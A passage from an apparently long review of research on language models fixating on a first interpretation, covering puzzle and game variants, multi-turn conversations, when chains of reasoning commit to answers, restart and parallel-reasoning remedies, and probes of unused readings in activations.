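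Alam then changed the prompts to call the two outcomes "KAP" and "POM" instead of winning and losing. Accuracy under the opposite rules rose to 63.1%, only about two points below accuracy under the usual rules. When the prompt added that KAP meant a favourable outcome and POM an unfavourable one, accuracy fell back to 53.5%. The idea of winning therefore triggered the habit, since without it the models could read the boards and apply the opposite rules almost as well as the usual ones.

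Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy to 85.0% under the usual rules and 74.1% under the opposite ones, a gap of about 11 points. Combining reasoning with the neutral words reduced the gap to 0.7 points (84.8% against 84.1%).

These results also suggest that greater capability does not always make fixation worse, although board games are very different from medicine. GPT-5.2 lost 12 points under the opposite rules, while the older GPT-4.1 lost 19. Claude Sonnet 4.0 lost 6, while the newer Sonnet 4.5 gained 5 and was the only one of the 14 models to improve.

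### Reasoning models that correct the question

Long reasoning can make a model worse at revising its first reading. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered well-known problems so that the standard solution no longer worked. One is the puzzle about a pair of rabbits that breed every month, whose population grows according to the Fibonacci sequence. In the altered version, the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model dismissed this answer as too trivial to be intended, decided that the rabbits were only temporarily infertile, and went back to the Fibonacci answer.

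The set has 80 puzzles, all variations on ten basic ideas, and 84 maths problems. For the maths problems, a language model proposed five altered versions of each original. Another model and a human checker then removed any that were contradictory, unsolvable or too close to the original, leaving 84 of 1,100.

A model might fail these problems because it overlooked the new condition. To exclude such cases, Jang and colleagues had a judge model read the first 15 paragraphs of each attempt, and they scored only the attempts whose reasoning had taken the condition into account. Switching on Qwen3-32B's long reasoning lowered its score from 74% to 38% on the puzzles, and from 45% to 33% on altered problems from the AIME, an American maths competition. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, scored about 70% on the puzzles with reasoning on or off.

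The failed attempts followed three patterns: trying one interpretation after another until the plain one got lost, assuming that the user had made a typing error, and attending to only part of the instructions. Suspecting a typing error is sometimes reasonable, since a person who sends a near-copy of a famous puzzle may well want the famous one. Jang and colleagues therefore added a note saying that the problem contained no such errors and that the model should follow it as written. Qwen3-32B's score on the altered AIME problems rose from 33% to between 38% and 45%, depending on the note's wording. Each figure is uncertain by about seven points, so the note may have helped only slightly.

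Cutting the reasoning off after 2,000 tokens worked better on the altered problems, raising the score to 54%, but it lowered the score on the original AIME problems from 75% to 31%. A limit like this helps only if someone already knows that the problem has been altered.

### Red herrings

An earlier test used puzzles that human writers had designed to mislead. In the British quiz show *Only Connect*, contestants sort a wall of sixteen clues into four connected groups. On one wall, Churchill, Marx and Castro suggest historical figures, but Castro belongs with Canal Street, Chelsea and Darlinghurst, which are gay villages. In *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings*, Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues (2023) gave 494 of these walls to the March 2023 version of GPT-4. It solved at most 7, while the show's contestants had solved 285.

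To test how much the red herrings mattered, the researchers shuffled whole groups between walls, which kept the clues and connections but broke up most of the deliberate overlaps. GPT-4 then solved up to 68 walls, roughly ten times as many as before. It still failed on more than 400, so much of its trouble had other causes, perhaps the British trivia. In another version, without any red herrings, it solved up to 471. That version also replaced the show's obscure connections with plain word categories, so the improvement can't all be due to the missing red herrings.

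### Evidence that arrives in pieces

When evidence comes in sequence, an early impression can affect how a model interprets what follows. One way to check is to reorder the evidence, which should not change a careful reader's conclusion. In *Introducing RoséBench*, Kucharski gave models a list of 100 statements and asked how many were about rosé wine and not the flower. The correct number was 30. Ten of the flower statements were clear, and the rest of the list was ambiguous. When the clear statements came first, many models answered about 30. The estimates were very different when the list was reversed, and they varied widely when it was shuffled. Poor counting may explain some of this, but the test shows that a model's answer can depend on where the clearest clues appear.

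Most people reveal what they want from an assistant over several messages. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) imitated this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting 600 complete requests into pieces, which a simulated user then revealed one at a time. One request concerns a boy called Jay who is making snowballs:

- How long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
- He is preparing for a fight with his sister.
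- He can make 20 snowballs an hour.
- He wants 60 in total.
- Two melt every 15 minutes.

After the fourth message, the answer appears to be three hours. The fifth message changes it to five, because eight snowballs melt every hour and Jay gains only 12. This new information is consistent with what the user said before, but it contradicts what an assistant has assumed if it has already answered "three hours".

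Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, on tasks that included writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. Scores were on average 39% lower when a request arrived in pieces over several messages than when it arrived all at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on code, for example, fell from 97% to 68%. Dividing the request into pieces did little damage by itself, since models given all the pieces in one message kept about 95% of their original performance. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, performance fell even when the request was split across only two messages.

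The models could still do the tasks. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and found that scores in the best runs fell by only 16%, while the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. They attribute this partly to models proposing a full solution too early, filling gaps with assumptions, and then relying on it too heavily. The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. They wrote longer replies, which tended to contain more assumptions.

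One comparison nearly isolates the effect of the earlier conversation. At the end of some conversations, the simulated user restated every piece of the request in a single message, and GPT-4o's score rose from 59% to 77%. It scored 91% when it received the same list with no conversation before it. The 14-point difference can't be due to forgotten or missing information, because the final message contained all of it. The earlier exchange, including GPT-4o's own premature answers, was still affecting the result.

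Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, likewise argue that the models have the necessary ability. They blame a mismatch between what users intend and what models take them to mean, and report that their method substantially reduces the loss. GPT-4o's 91% supports their claim about ability, but it doesn't explain why a complete restatement fails to close the gap.

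### Overlooked or rejected?

A wrong final answer doesn't show whether the model ever considered the right one. A model that answers "pneumothorax" when the patient has an embolism may never have considered embolism, or may have considered it and rejected it.

Models' written reasoning gives some indication of how they handle evidence against a first reading. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the errors of three models, including itself, and human experts checked a sample. In over 35% of GPT-5's errors, the reasoning never mentioned the decisive evidence. When it did, the more common fault was analysing the evidence too little, but in some cases GPT-5 invented a medical mechanism to make it fit the wrong diagnosis. These findings don't show whether GPT-5 ever considered the correct diagnosis.

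In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) studied how six open models diagnose faults in cloud software, and checked directly whether the models considered alternative causes. A fault in one component can trigger alerts in many others, so the models had to work back from the alerts to the cause. In most runs, they could look up how the components were connected as they went. Their final answer had to rank three possible causes, but a model could fill that list after seriously investigating only one.

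GPT-5 therefore served as the judge again, reading 3,073 records of the whole process and marking two faults separately. It marked anchoring when a model went straight to one cause and raised fewer than two reasonable alternatives, or planned to investigate several and never did. It marked a failure to update when a model kept a claim that later evidence contradicted. For example, a model might assume that a service runs on host 4, look it up, find that it runs on host 2, and still give a diagnosis that depends on host 4.

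The smallest Llama model and Cohere's Command R+ showed anchoring and similar faults more often than the Qwen models. Anchoring and failure to update were each associated with accuracy at least 15 percentage points lower. This is only a correlation, and difficult cases may cause both poor reasoning and wrong answers. The records also contain only what the models wrote, and FLAN-T5's results on ambiguous sentences suggest that a model can allow for a reading it never states.

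## When does a line of reasoning settle, and does restarting help?

A model's written reasoning shows which diagnoses or causes it discussed, but not which answer it would have given if stopped partway through. To find that out, researchers cut the reasoning off at some point, add a cue such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and read the model's probability for each answer. Repeating this at several points shows where the model committed to an answer, meaning where its answer stopped changing.

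### Forcing an answer along the way

Consider again the MedEinst patient with stabbing chest pain and a past blood clot, whose correct diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism. Suppose a model reasons about him at length and concludes that he has a pneumothorax. With invented numbers, the forced answers might look like this:

| Reasoning completed | Pneumothorax | Embolism | Something else | Forced answer |
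|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38% | 45% | 17% | Embolism |
| 25% | 48% | 37% | 15% | Pneumothorax |
| 50% | 43% | 46% | 11% | Embolism |
| 75% | 70% | 22% | 8% | Pneumothorax |
| 100% | 91% | 7% | 2% | Pneumothorax |

Pneumothorax takes the lead at 25% but loses it at 50%. The model therefore commits at 75%, the earliest check from which pneumothorax stays ahead until the end. The change happens between 50% and 75%, and checking after every sentence would locate it more precisely.

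The table shows that this model would have given the right diagnosis if someone had stopped it at the start or at the halfway point, but its answer did not stay correct after either point. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between whether a model can produce the correct answer when asked at a given point and whether the answer stays correct at every later point.

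If the software always picks the most probable token, a model allowed to continue from any point in its original response will reproduce the rest of that response. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* that getting the same final answer each time would then not show that the model had already settled. Forcing an answer at each point avoids this problem, but the cue may push a model to choose when it would otherwise have kept deliberating. The method therefore measures what a model would answer if it had to answer at that point.

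### How early do models settle?

Zhang and colleagues worked with questions that have only two possible answers, which allows an exact definition. At each token, they computed

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

where each P is the probability that the model would complete its response with that verdict. A δ of 2 means that the model favours "yes" by about 7 to 1, or 88%. The model has committed at the first token where δ favours its eventual answer by at least 2, provided that the other answer never takes the lead again before the verdict appears.

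Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was given 352 problems. Most asked whether the sum of four numbers was even, and the model had to fill in a five-line template that ended with its verdict. On average, it committed to its verdict 17 to 31 tokens before stating it, depending on the type of problem, in responses of roughly 37 to 54 tokens. In a second run with stricter control of the format, this lead shrank to 3.5 to 14 tokens. In the templates for even sums, the line before the verdict already gives "even" or "odd", so a lead of three or four tokens may mean only that the model has just written the answer in other words.

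When a model reasons for longer, it can settle on an answer long before it finishes. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) made three open models give an answer after every sentence of their reasoning on maths, logic and science problems. The probability of the final answer usually rose in a jump rather than gradually. For gpt-oss-20b on one set of maths problems, the most influential sentence typically raised the model's confidence 4.6 times as much as the second most influential. The timing of the jump depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 often settled after 13 to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68%.

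After the jump, the models often expressed doubts and rechecked their work, but this had little effect on the answer. Scalena and colleagues tested this by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME problems. The model kept its answer 95% of the time when they changed a fifth of the numbers after the jump, but only 61% of the time when they changed a fifth of those before it and dropped the rest of the reasoning. A model may therefore write "let me double-check" without reconsidering anything.

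Before the jump, gpt-oss-20b in many cases held a different answer for a while, at an average probability of 69%, and then gave it up. The researchers left out problems the model could solve without reasoning, and cases where reasoning raised its confidence by less than 50 percentage points, so these results don't show how often a model settles before it has written anything.

Early commitment to wrong answers is also common in models that reason about images. In *The Image Still Has a Say*, Pan, Xu and Shen (2026) took multiple-choice questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered incorrectly and scored every option after 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the reasoning. They called a commitment premature if the wrong option took the lead by the halfway point and kept it. On average, 33.8% of the errors in five sets of questions met this definition. In their example, the right option starts ahead, 28.5%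 to 26.8%. A quarter of the way through, the wrong option leads 28.5% to 26.6%, and it stays ahead until the end. This early lead is tiny, so a definition that required a clear margin, like the one for yes-or-no questions, would put the commitment later.

### The car wash

Sometimes the whole chain of thought makes little difference. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, gave Qwen3-8B a question from a user who wants a clean car, lives 100 metres from a car wash, and asks whether to walk or drive there. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. Jo collected 210 responses across five system prompts, with the model's long reasoning switched on and off. The model recommended walking in 194 responses, driving in 10, and neither in 6.

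An earlier version of the experiment had suggested that reasoning helped. It limited each response to 1,024 tokens, and with reasoning switched on, the share of wrong recommendations fell as low as 45% for some prompts. But 35 of those responses contained no recommendation at all, and when Jo read them, 31 had hit the limit mid-reasoning. The scoring had counted them as responses that didn't recommend walking. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, no responses were cut short, and the model recommended walking 85 to 100% of the time under every prompt. Excluding ten runs that always took the most probable token, it was wrong in 95 of 100 responses without long reasoning and 89 of 100 with it, a difference small enough that it could be chance.

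In one response that Jo examined, the model discussed the weather, effort and walking speed. It briefly raised the possibility that the car was already parked near the car wash, but didn't settle it. Telling the model that the car was in the user's driveway didn't solve the problem either. The failure may be closer to overlooking a fact than to rejecting it. The experiment covers only one small model and one question.

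Jo also looked for the commitment inside the network using an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation appeared, the oracle answered "walk" for 15 of 22 responses, compared with 4 of 23 readings taken from unrelated text. It also answered "walk" for five of the six responses that went on to recommend driving. Perhaps the model favours walking by default and occasionally reasons its way to driving. But six responses is a very small sample, and the oracle is sensitive to wording. When the text already contained the recommendation, the oracle identified "walk" in 11 of 16 cases if asked to choose between walking and driving, but in only 2 of 16 if asked what answer the model would give.

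### Settled answers can be right

None of these measurements can distinguish a correct commitment from an incorrect one. Zhang and colleagues' model got ten problems wrong, all comparisons of two sums, and it committed to the wrong answer in advance on eight. Its δ tracked the answer it was going to write, whether or not it was correct.

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, found the same in agents, which are models that work through a task in steps using tools such as search. They had Llama 3.1 70B answer 100 research questions ten times each and compared its activations at the fourth step across the ten runs, rather than looking for the point where one run stops changing. Similar activations meant that the agent had settled on a way of handling the question. When the activations were more similar, the number of steps tended to vary less between runs (a correlation of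 −0.35).

Similarity between the activations had little relation to accuracy. On a scale where 1 means that the activations point in exactly the same direction, it averaged 0.903 for the 62 questions the agent usually got right and 0.932 for 21 questions where the agent kept giving the same wrong answer. Much of the similarity arose because the agent had read the same documents in different runs. Once the researchers accounted for overlap in the retrieved text, similarity was no longer linked to consistent behaviour.

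They conclude that settling isn't a failure in itself. It is premature if the agent has not yet gathered or used evidence that would have changed its course, but they did not directly observe this in their experiments. They also told the agent to commit to a strategy. Its runs were 28% less variable than with an irrelevant instruction of the same length, but its accuracy was 90.8%, compared with 90.2% with the irrelevant instruction and 92.3% with neither.

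A rough calculation shows why early settling alone is a poor warning that an answer is wrong. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. If 34% of the wrong answers settle by the halfway point, as in Pan and colleagues' study, a test for early settling flags 68 of them. But many questions are easy, and a model should settle on those quickly. If 60% of the 800 right answers also settle by halfway, the test flags another 480. Only 12% of the flagged answers are then wrong, compared with 20% of all answers, so early settling would be a mild sign that the model is right. The 60% is a made-up figure, because Pan and colleagues applied their test only to wrong answers.

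### The answer now and the answer at the end

A live alarm is also difficult because commitment is defined by what happens afterwards. At 25% in the table above, nobody could have known that pneumothorax would lose its lead and then regain it. Zhang and colleagues tried a simple rule that stopped the model as soon as δ reached 2 in either direction and had kept the same sign for three tokens. On the three kinds of problem about even sums, the answer at that point matched the eventual one only 51 to 52% of the time, which is about chance. On the comparisons, where the model changed sides less often, it matched 95% of the time. Rules tuned on other examples matched 90 to 100% of the time, but most of them did not stop the model until it was about two-thirds of the way through the template.

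Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, make the distinction precise with two probabilities:

- π is the chance that the answer the model would give now is correct;
- Φ is the chance that the answer it will end with is correct.

The expected gain in accuracy from stopping now is π − Φ, the chance that the current answer is right minus the chance that the final answer will be. Suppose two runs each have a 50% chance of ending with the right answer, but the current answer has a 75% chance of being right in the first run and a 25% chance in the second. Stopping would raise expected accuracy by 25 percentage points in the first run and lower it by 25 in the second. A monitor that predicted only the final result would give the same prediction for both. Tracking that prediction over time wouldn't help either, because a perfect forecast of the final result shouldn't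 rise or fall on average, whether the remaining reasoning will help or do damage. This is the martingale property behind He and colleagues' test for belief entrenchment.

Zhou and colleagues found 379 points where a small reasoning model held the correct answer to a maths problem, and had it continue four times from each. On average, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points. The model kept the right answer in all four continuations at 348 of the points. They then tried to mislead the model at 90 of these points by inserting a sentence that claimed it had made an error and stated a wrong answer. The model was right only 32% of the time when forced to answer immediately, but 94% of the time when allowed to continue, almost exactly as often as without the false correction. Its immediate answer was therefore a poor guide to whether it would recover.

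Long reasoning is not a reliable warning sign either. Accuracy among unfinished runs tends to fall as the token count rises, but this doesn't necessarily mean the extra thinking does harm. Zhou and colleagues found that this accuracy fell by about 8 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens for their small model, because runs on easier problems had finished and dropped out of the average. The runs that continued through this stretch improved by about 8 points.

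### Cutting out the wrong turn

A useful detector therefore has to look for a mistake as well as a settled answer. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the makers of MedEinst, built such a detector in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*. They define a trap as the earliest passage where a model makes a wrong assumption, an unjustified leap or an improper simplification that restricts its later reasoning. A small arithmetic slip doesn't count. In one geometry problem, a model assumed that the corners of a polygon all lay on one circle, and everything it wrote afterwards depended on that assumption.

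They trained the detector as follows:

1. Collect 6,000 reasoning traces from four models on 1,500 difficult maths problems, and divide each trace into numbered passages.
2. Give a judge model the trace and the correct answer, and have it mark the trap and any later passages that question it.
3. Continue 36 times from points after the trap, preferably where the model was already checking itself. The share of continuations that reach the right answer is the escape probability.
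4. Train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to predict the trap's position and the escape probability from the problem and the reasoning alone.

When the detector is in use, it no longer has access to the correct answer. If it predicts at least a 60% chance that the model will escape the trap, the software lets the reasoning continue. Below 60%, the software deletes everything from the trap onwards and has the model continue from there. At 10% or less, the software also makes the sampling more random or adds a note telling the model to rethink the problem from scratch.

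The judge found traps in 89% of 484 wrong solutions. This high rate is unsurprising, because the judge had the correct answer and instructions to identify one trap in each trace, and most wrong solutions contain an earliest serious mistake. The judge also made errors. When preparing the training data, the researchers discarded 406 traces where it had reported a trap that the model never escaped, even though the model's final answer was correct.

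The restart experiments are better evidence that a wrong assumption impairs later reasoning. gpt-oss-20b reached the right answer 17.5% of the time when it restarted from just before the trap, but only 6.7% of the time when it restarted from a later passage where it had been checking its work. The two smaller models showed the same pattern. Leaving the mistake in the text made recovery much less likely, even when the model was already expressing doubt. But more than 80% of restarts from before the trap also failed, perhaps because the model made the same mistake again or because the problem was too hard.

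The table shows average accuracy on four maths competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Ordinary attempts | With restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-8B | 64.5% | 69.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.0% | 68.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The restarts increased the number of tokens by 31%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the largest model gained nothing because much of its reasoning was already nearly right, and cutting it in the wrong place discarded good work. The detector is also a much smaller model than the one it was correcting, which probably made errors harder to detect.

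False alarms also reduced the 20-billion-parameter model's accuracy. Across four of the five benchmarks, it averaged about 71.5% with no restarts and 73.9% with the full method. When the software restarted the model at every trap the detector reported, regardless of the escape probability, accuracy fell to 69.1%, which was worse than not restarting at all.

The influence of earlier text can also be weakened without a restart. Pan and colleagues left the faulty reasoning in place and changed only how the model produced its final answer. They had first measured how much the picture contributed to each option by replacing it with a blank, blurred or unrelated one. By the end of the reasoning, the real picture added 7.4 points to the right option's probability and 1.5 to the wrong one's, although the wrong option was still ahead. They then shifted some of the model's attention, which determines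 how much each part of the input affects the next token, from the recent reasoning to the relevant parts of the picture. This raised accuracy by an average of 2.6 points across six models and five benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it corrected 7 to 18% of the wrong answers, depending on the benchmark, and made 1 to 3% of the right ones wrong.

### Several attempts at once

A system can start several lines of reasoning, which may not all make the same mistake, instead of looking for the mistake in one. In *ParaThinker*, Wen, Su and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's first steps can give it "tunnel vision". They took failed attempts at AIME problems by a 1.5-billion-parameter model, kept the first 100 to 1,600 tokens of each, and had the same model continue from there. The more of the failed attempt they kept, the less often the model reached the correct answer.

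ParaThinker trains a model to write up to eight lines of reasoning in parallel. Each line starts with a different marker, and the model has access only to the question and that line while writing it. When one line finishes, they all stop, and the model writes a final answer with access to all of them. Majority voting is a simpler alternative in which the model makes several separate attempts and the most common answer is chosen. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of maths problems.

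| Method | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, up to 16,000 tokens | 49.2% | 67.4% |
| One attempt, up to 128,000 tokens | 49.8% | 68.9% |
| Eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens, majority vote | 60.4% | 76.4% |
| ParaThinker, eight lines of up to 16,000 tokens | 63.2% | 77.0% |

Making eight attempts helped a great deal, but letting one attempt run eight times as long barely helped. Plain voting therefore provides most of ParaThinker's advantage over a single attempt. Voting needs short answers that software can compare, however. Merging the lines of reasoning, as ParaThinker does, could in principle also work for an essay or a computer program, but Wen and colleagues leave that for later work. Their method also needs enough tokens for each line. On one year's AIME problems, eight lines sharing a total of 16,000 tokens scored 22%, compared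 with 26% for a single line with the same total.

### Why separate attempts can share a mistake

Voting helps when the right answer is the most common one. If a model has a 60% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, the majority of nine independent attempts will be right about 73% of the time. But Qwen3-8B recommended driving to the car wash, the correct answer, only about 5% of the time. At that rate, nine attempts have a 37% chance of including at least one correct answer, but the majority will be wrong more than 99.9% of the time, so voting will almost always discard any correct answer they produce.

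Separate attempts don't share their reasoning, but they do share the prompt and the model's weights. If either favours a misleading reading, it will do so in every attempt. Llama 3-70B had a strong default on questions like the one about spas. Eight attempts at such a question would probably give eight versions of the same reading, and their agreement would look like confirmation. More generally, Zhou and colleagues note that averaging the beliefs of several runs reduces random errors but doesn't remove any drift the runs share.

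The attempts overlap in their temporary answers as well as their final ones. Scalena and colleagues compared the answers that pairs of gpt-oss-20b's attempts at the same maths problem held before settling. In a typical pair, 71% of all the temporary answers appeared in both attempts.

Training can make this worse. *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity* (2026) examined 1,156 pairs of parallel lines of reasoning from a model trained with RL to reason in parallel, and almost 62% of the pairs scored at least 0.9 for similarity. RL reinforces the highest-scoring approach, so the model had learned to write that approach twice in different words. The paper proposes penalising lines that begin alike, since the important choices come early. *OPE* (2026) also identifies redundant lines as the main limit on parallel reasoning, and uses outlines to steer the lines in different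 directions.

These remedies vary the method of solving a problem, which may not be enough if the model has misunderstood the problem. For example, calculating the time it takes to walk 100 metres to a car wash in two different ways doesn't help someone who needs to get their car there. Getting a different reading usually requires changing something the attempts have in common. Developers can train a model to give several answers, or show a fresh instance one piece of evidence without the surrounding story. They can also change the question. Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 answer a rewritten version for each reading, which found more readings than fifty separate attempts at the original.

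## Does the rejected reading survive inside the network?

Models can often work with a second reading once someone states it, even if they didn't raise it. It is less clear whether that reading was already in the activations when the model gave its usual answer, or whether the new wording supplied it. If a rejected reading leaves a trace, software might use that trace to detect lock-in that the model's text doesn't reveal.

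Studies of such traces can establish three different things, which are easy to confuse. Take the patient with stabbing chest pain and a past blood clot, and a model that answers "pneumothorax":

- Decoding: a researcher can tell from the activations that embolism is a candidate.
- Use: when the researcher changes that part of the activations, the model's output changes.
- Statement: the model writes that the patient may have an embolism.

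A network can carry information that never affects its output. It can also use information that doesn't appear in the text it generates. And that text can include doubts that make no difference, as often happened when gpt-oss-20b rechecked its work after settling on an answer.

### How a probe works

The usual tool for decoding is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on another model's activations. To build one that detects ambiguous sentences, they would:

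1. Collect sentences and label each one ambiguous or clear.
2. Run the language model on them and record its activations at a chosen word and layer (a layer is one of the network's successive stages of processing).
3. Find a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for ambiguous sentences and low for clear ones.
4. Test these weights on sentences that played no part in step 3.

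If h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant, a linear probe estimates

P(ambiguous) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

High accuracy on new sentences shows that the activations differ between the two groups, but the groups may differ in something other than ambiguity. If the ambiguous sentences end in "telescope" and the clear ones in "book", a probe can succeed by recognising the last word. A good test therefore keeps some words out of the training set and compares the probe with a classifier given only the words. Another control trains the same kind of probe to predict arbitrary labels assigned to words. If this second probe does just as well, the first may be memorising its examples.

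Even a probe that passes these tests doesn't show that the network uses the information. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, note that probes often pick up information that the model doesn't use.

Causal editing is a stronger test. The researcher pauses the network partway through, changes some activations, and runs the remaining layers. If an edit towards reading B raises the probability of text that fits B, and random edits of the same size do not, the network uses that part of its activations. A failed edit is harder to interpret, because it may have been too small or in the wrong layer.

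### Ambiguity that probes detect and models miss

In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared probes with direct questions. They started from ambiguous sentences such as "The man saw the woman with the telescope" and changed a word or two. If "binoculars" replaces "telescope", both readings remain plausible. If "book" replaces it, the grammar still allows both, but nobody uses a book to see someone, so the researchers labelled the sentence clear.

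Four models with about 7 billion parameters had to judge whether such sentences were ambiguous. On the 1,097 sentences with this kind of grammatical ambiguity, their average accuracy ranged from 36% to 53%. Llama-3 scored 46%. Gemma scored highest, but it answered "yes" to almost everything.

Probes trained on the activations of Llama-3 and Gemma did much better. At the last noun and the final punctuation mark, they were at least 90% accurate from the fifth layer onwards. At the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer, they reached 85 to 90% from the twelfth layer.

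The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The probes were trained and tested on only 142 variants of the telescope sentence, where the last noun largely determines the label. A probe could do well by learning which nouns are viewing instruments, without detecting two readings. The probes also scored 60 to 70% at the first noun and the verb. The models process text from left to right, so the activations at "man" can't contain information about whether a telescope or a book comes later. That score must come from something else, such as unequal numbers of ambiguous and clear sentences, so 60 to 70% is a fairer baseline than 50%.

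Karamolegkou and colleagues did not edit the activations, so their result concerns only decoding. It does suggest that the information needed for a better answer was available when the model answered.

### Garden-path sentences

A garden-path sentence leads the reader to one interpretation and then rules it out. For example:

*Even though the band left the party went on.*

Most people who have read as far as "party" think the band left the party. The next word, "went", rules this out because it needs "party" as its subject. The correct reading is that the band left and the party went on. Both readings are possible at "party", so researchers can look for the correct one in the activations before any later word supports it.

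Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) did this with GPT-2 in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*. They first used a probe that estimates how closely each pair of words is linked in the sentence's grammar. The probe's output fitted the reading in which the band left the party up to the word "party", then fitted the correct reading after "went". GPT-2 can't change the activations it has already computed for earlier words, so the revision had to come from the activations for "went".

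They then built three probes that track a sentence's structure while it is still incomplete. They used each probe to edit GPT-2's activations in small steps so that the probe gave one reading a higher probability. With one probe, editing the second layer made continuations that fit the "party went on" reading about eight times as likely. Edits based on the other two didn't have the expected effect, even though one of those probes had predicted the steps of a grammatical analysis better than the successful one. So high decoding accuracy didn't guarantee that a probe had found something GPT-2 used.

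The successful edits still had small effects in absolute terms. If a continuation starts with a probability of one in a thousand, an eightfold increase leaves it below one in a hundred.

### Both readings at once

Hanna and Mueller identified more specific parts of the activations that support each reading. They used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to express a model's activations as a combination of thousands of features, nearly all of them zero at any given word. A person can often tell what a feature represents by reading the text where it is most active. In Pythia-70m, a very small language model, some features were active on the subjects of clauses and others on objects.

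One of their examples begins "After the politician signed the bill". If the bill is what the politician signed, a comma should come next. If "the bill" starts a new clause, the next word might be "was". The researchers measured the model's preference as

m = P(",") − P("was")

and estimated how much m would change if they set each feature to zero. They examined the most influential features by hand.

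On average, more than half the features for each reading were active on the ambiguous sentences, although Pythia gave the comma a higher probability than "was". To test whether the features controlled this result, Hanna and Mueller switched off the object features at "bill" and set the subject features to a high value. They also moved the signal for the end of a clause from "bill" back to "signed". Pythia then gave "was" the higher probability. Changing the same number of randomly chosen features had no effect.

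This is good evidence that a less favoured reading can be present and usable, but the account of how Pythia chooses is incomplete. A score of 1 would mean that the selected features reproduce the model's preference exactly, but they scored 3.48 for sentences like this one and 0.20 for a second type.

The readings also seemed to matter less once the sentence was over. Hanna and Mueller asked Gemma-2-2b, a larger model, questions that depended on the correct reading. An example is "Did the boy feed the chicken?" for the sentence "The boy fed the chicken smiled", in which someone fed the boy. Gemma answered 71 to 83% of its test questions correctly, depending on the type of sentence. But the features that had guided its prediction of the next word had little influence on these answers. The most influential features were unrelated to either reading, and many promoted "yes" or "no".

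A model may therefore answer a question about a sentence using a different process from the one it used to read the sentence, so asking it how it read something may not reliably detect lock-in. Hanna and Mueller also distinguish representing two readings from recognising that they conflict, and their experiments give evidence only of the first.

### Do models keep more readings open than people?

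People slow down sharply when a garden-path sentence rules out their first reading. For example, "The girl fed the lamb remained calm" means that the girl who was fed the lamb remained calm. In sentences like this, readers spend more than 300 milliseconds longer on the word that settles the meaning and the two after it than they do when the sentence begins "The girl who was fed". GPT-2 also assigns these words a lower probability in the ambiguous version, but the delay predicted from its probabilities is only about 8 milliseconds.

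Perhaps language models cope better because they keep more parses open, a parse being one grammatical analysis of the words so far. A model's surprise at a word is −log₂ P(word), measured in bits, and the word's probability is an average over parses:

P(word) = sum over parses of P(parse) × P(word | parse)

Suppose a reader gives 90% probability to the wrong parse and 10% to the right one. The next word has a probability of 0.1% under the wrong parse and 10% under the right one. Its overall probability is then about 1.1%, which is 6.5 bits of surprise. If the reader had dropped the right parse, the probability would be 0.1% and the surprise about 10 bits.

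Timkey, Dillon and Linzen tested this explanation in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026). Nobody can directly set the number of parses that GPT-2 keeps open, so they trained 20 recurrent neural network grammars, which build explicit parses as they predict words. These models keep only the most probable parses after each word, and the researchers varied the number kept, called the beam width, from 1 to 1,000. They used people's reading times on ordinary sentences to convert the models' surprise into milliseconds, then compared the predicted times with how long people took to read garden-path sentences.

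Narrower beams generally increased the predicted delay, with the largest effects at widths of about 2 to 10. A width of 1 had the smallest effect, because the single remaining parse was often poor even when the sentence was unambiguous. No width produced a delay close to the human one. Even when Timkey and colleagues removed every parse that fitted the correct reading, the predicted delay was far too short. The models gave the decisive word too high a probability even under a reading that made it ungrammatical.

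The number of open parses therefore can't explain the difference. Timkey and colleagues suggest that people also go back and reanalyse the sentence, which a measure of surprise doesn't capture. Wider beams gave better predictions for ordinary sentences, which counts against the idea that people are limited to a few parses.

The study shows that mild surprise is poor evidence that a model has kept another reading, since surprise was only mild in these models when they had no correct parse left. It doesn't show how many parses GPT-2 keeps.

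### Competing answers outside grammar

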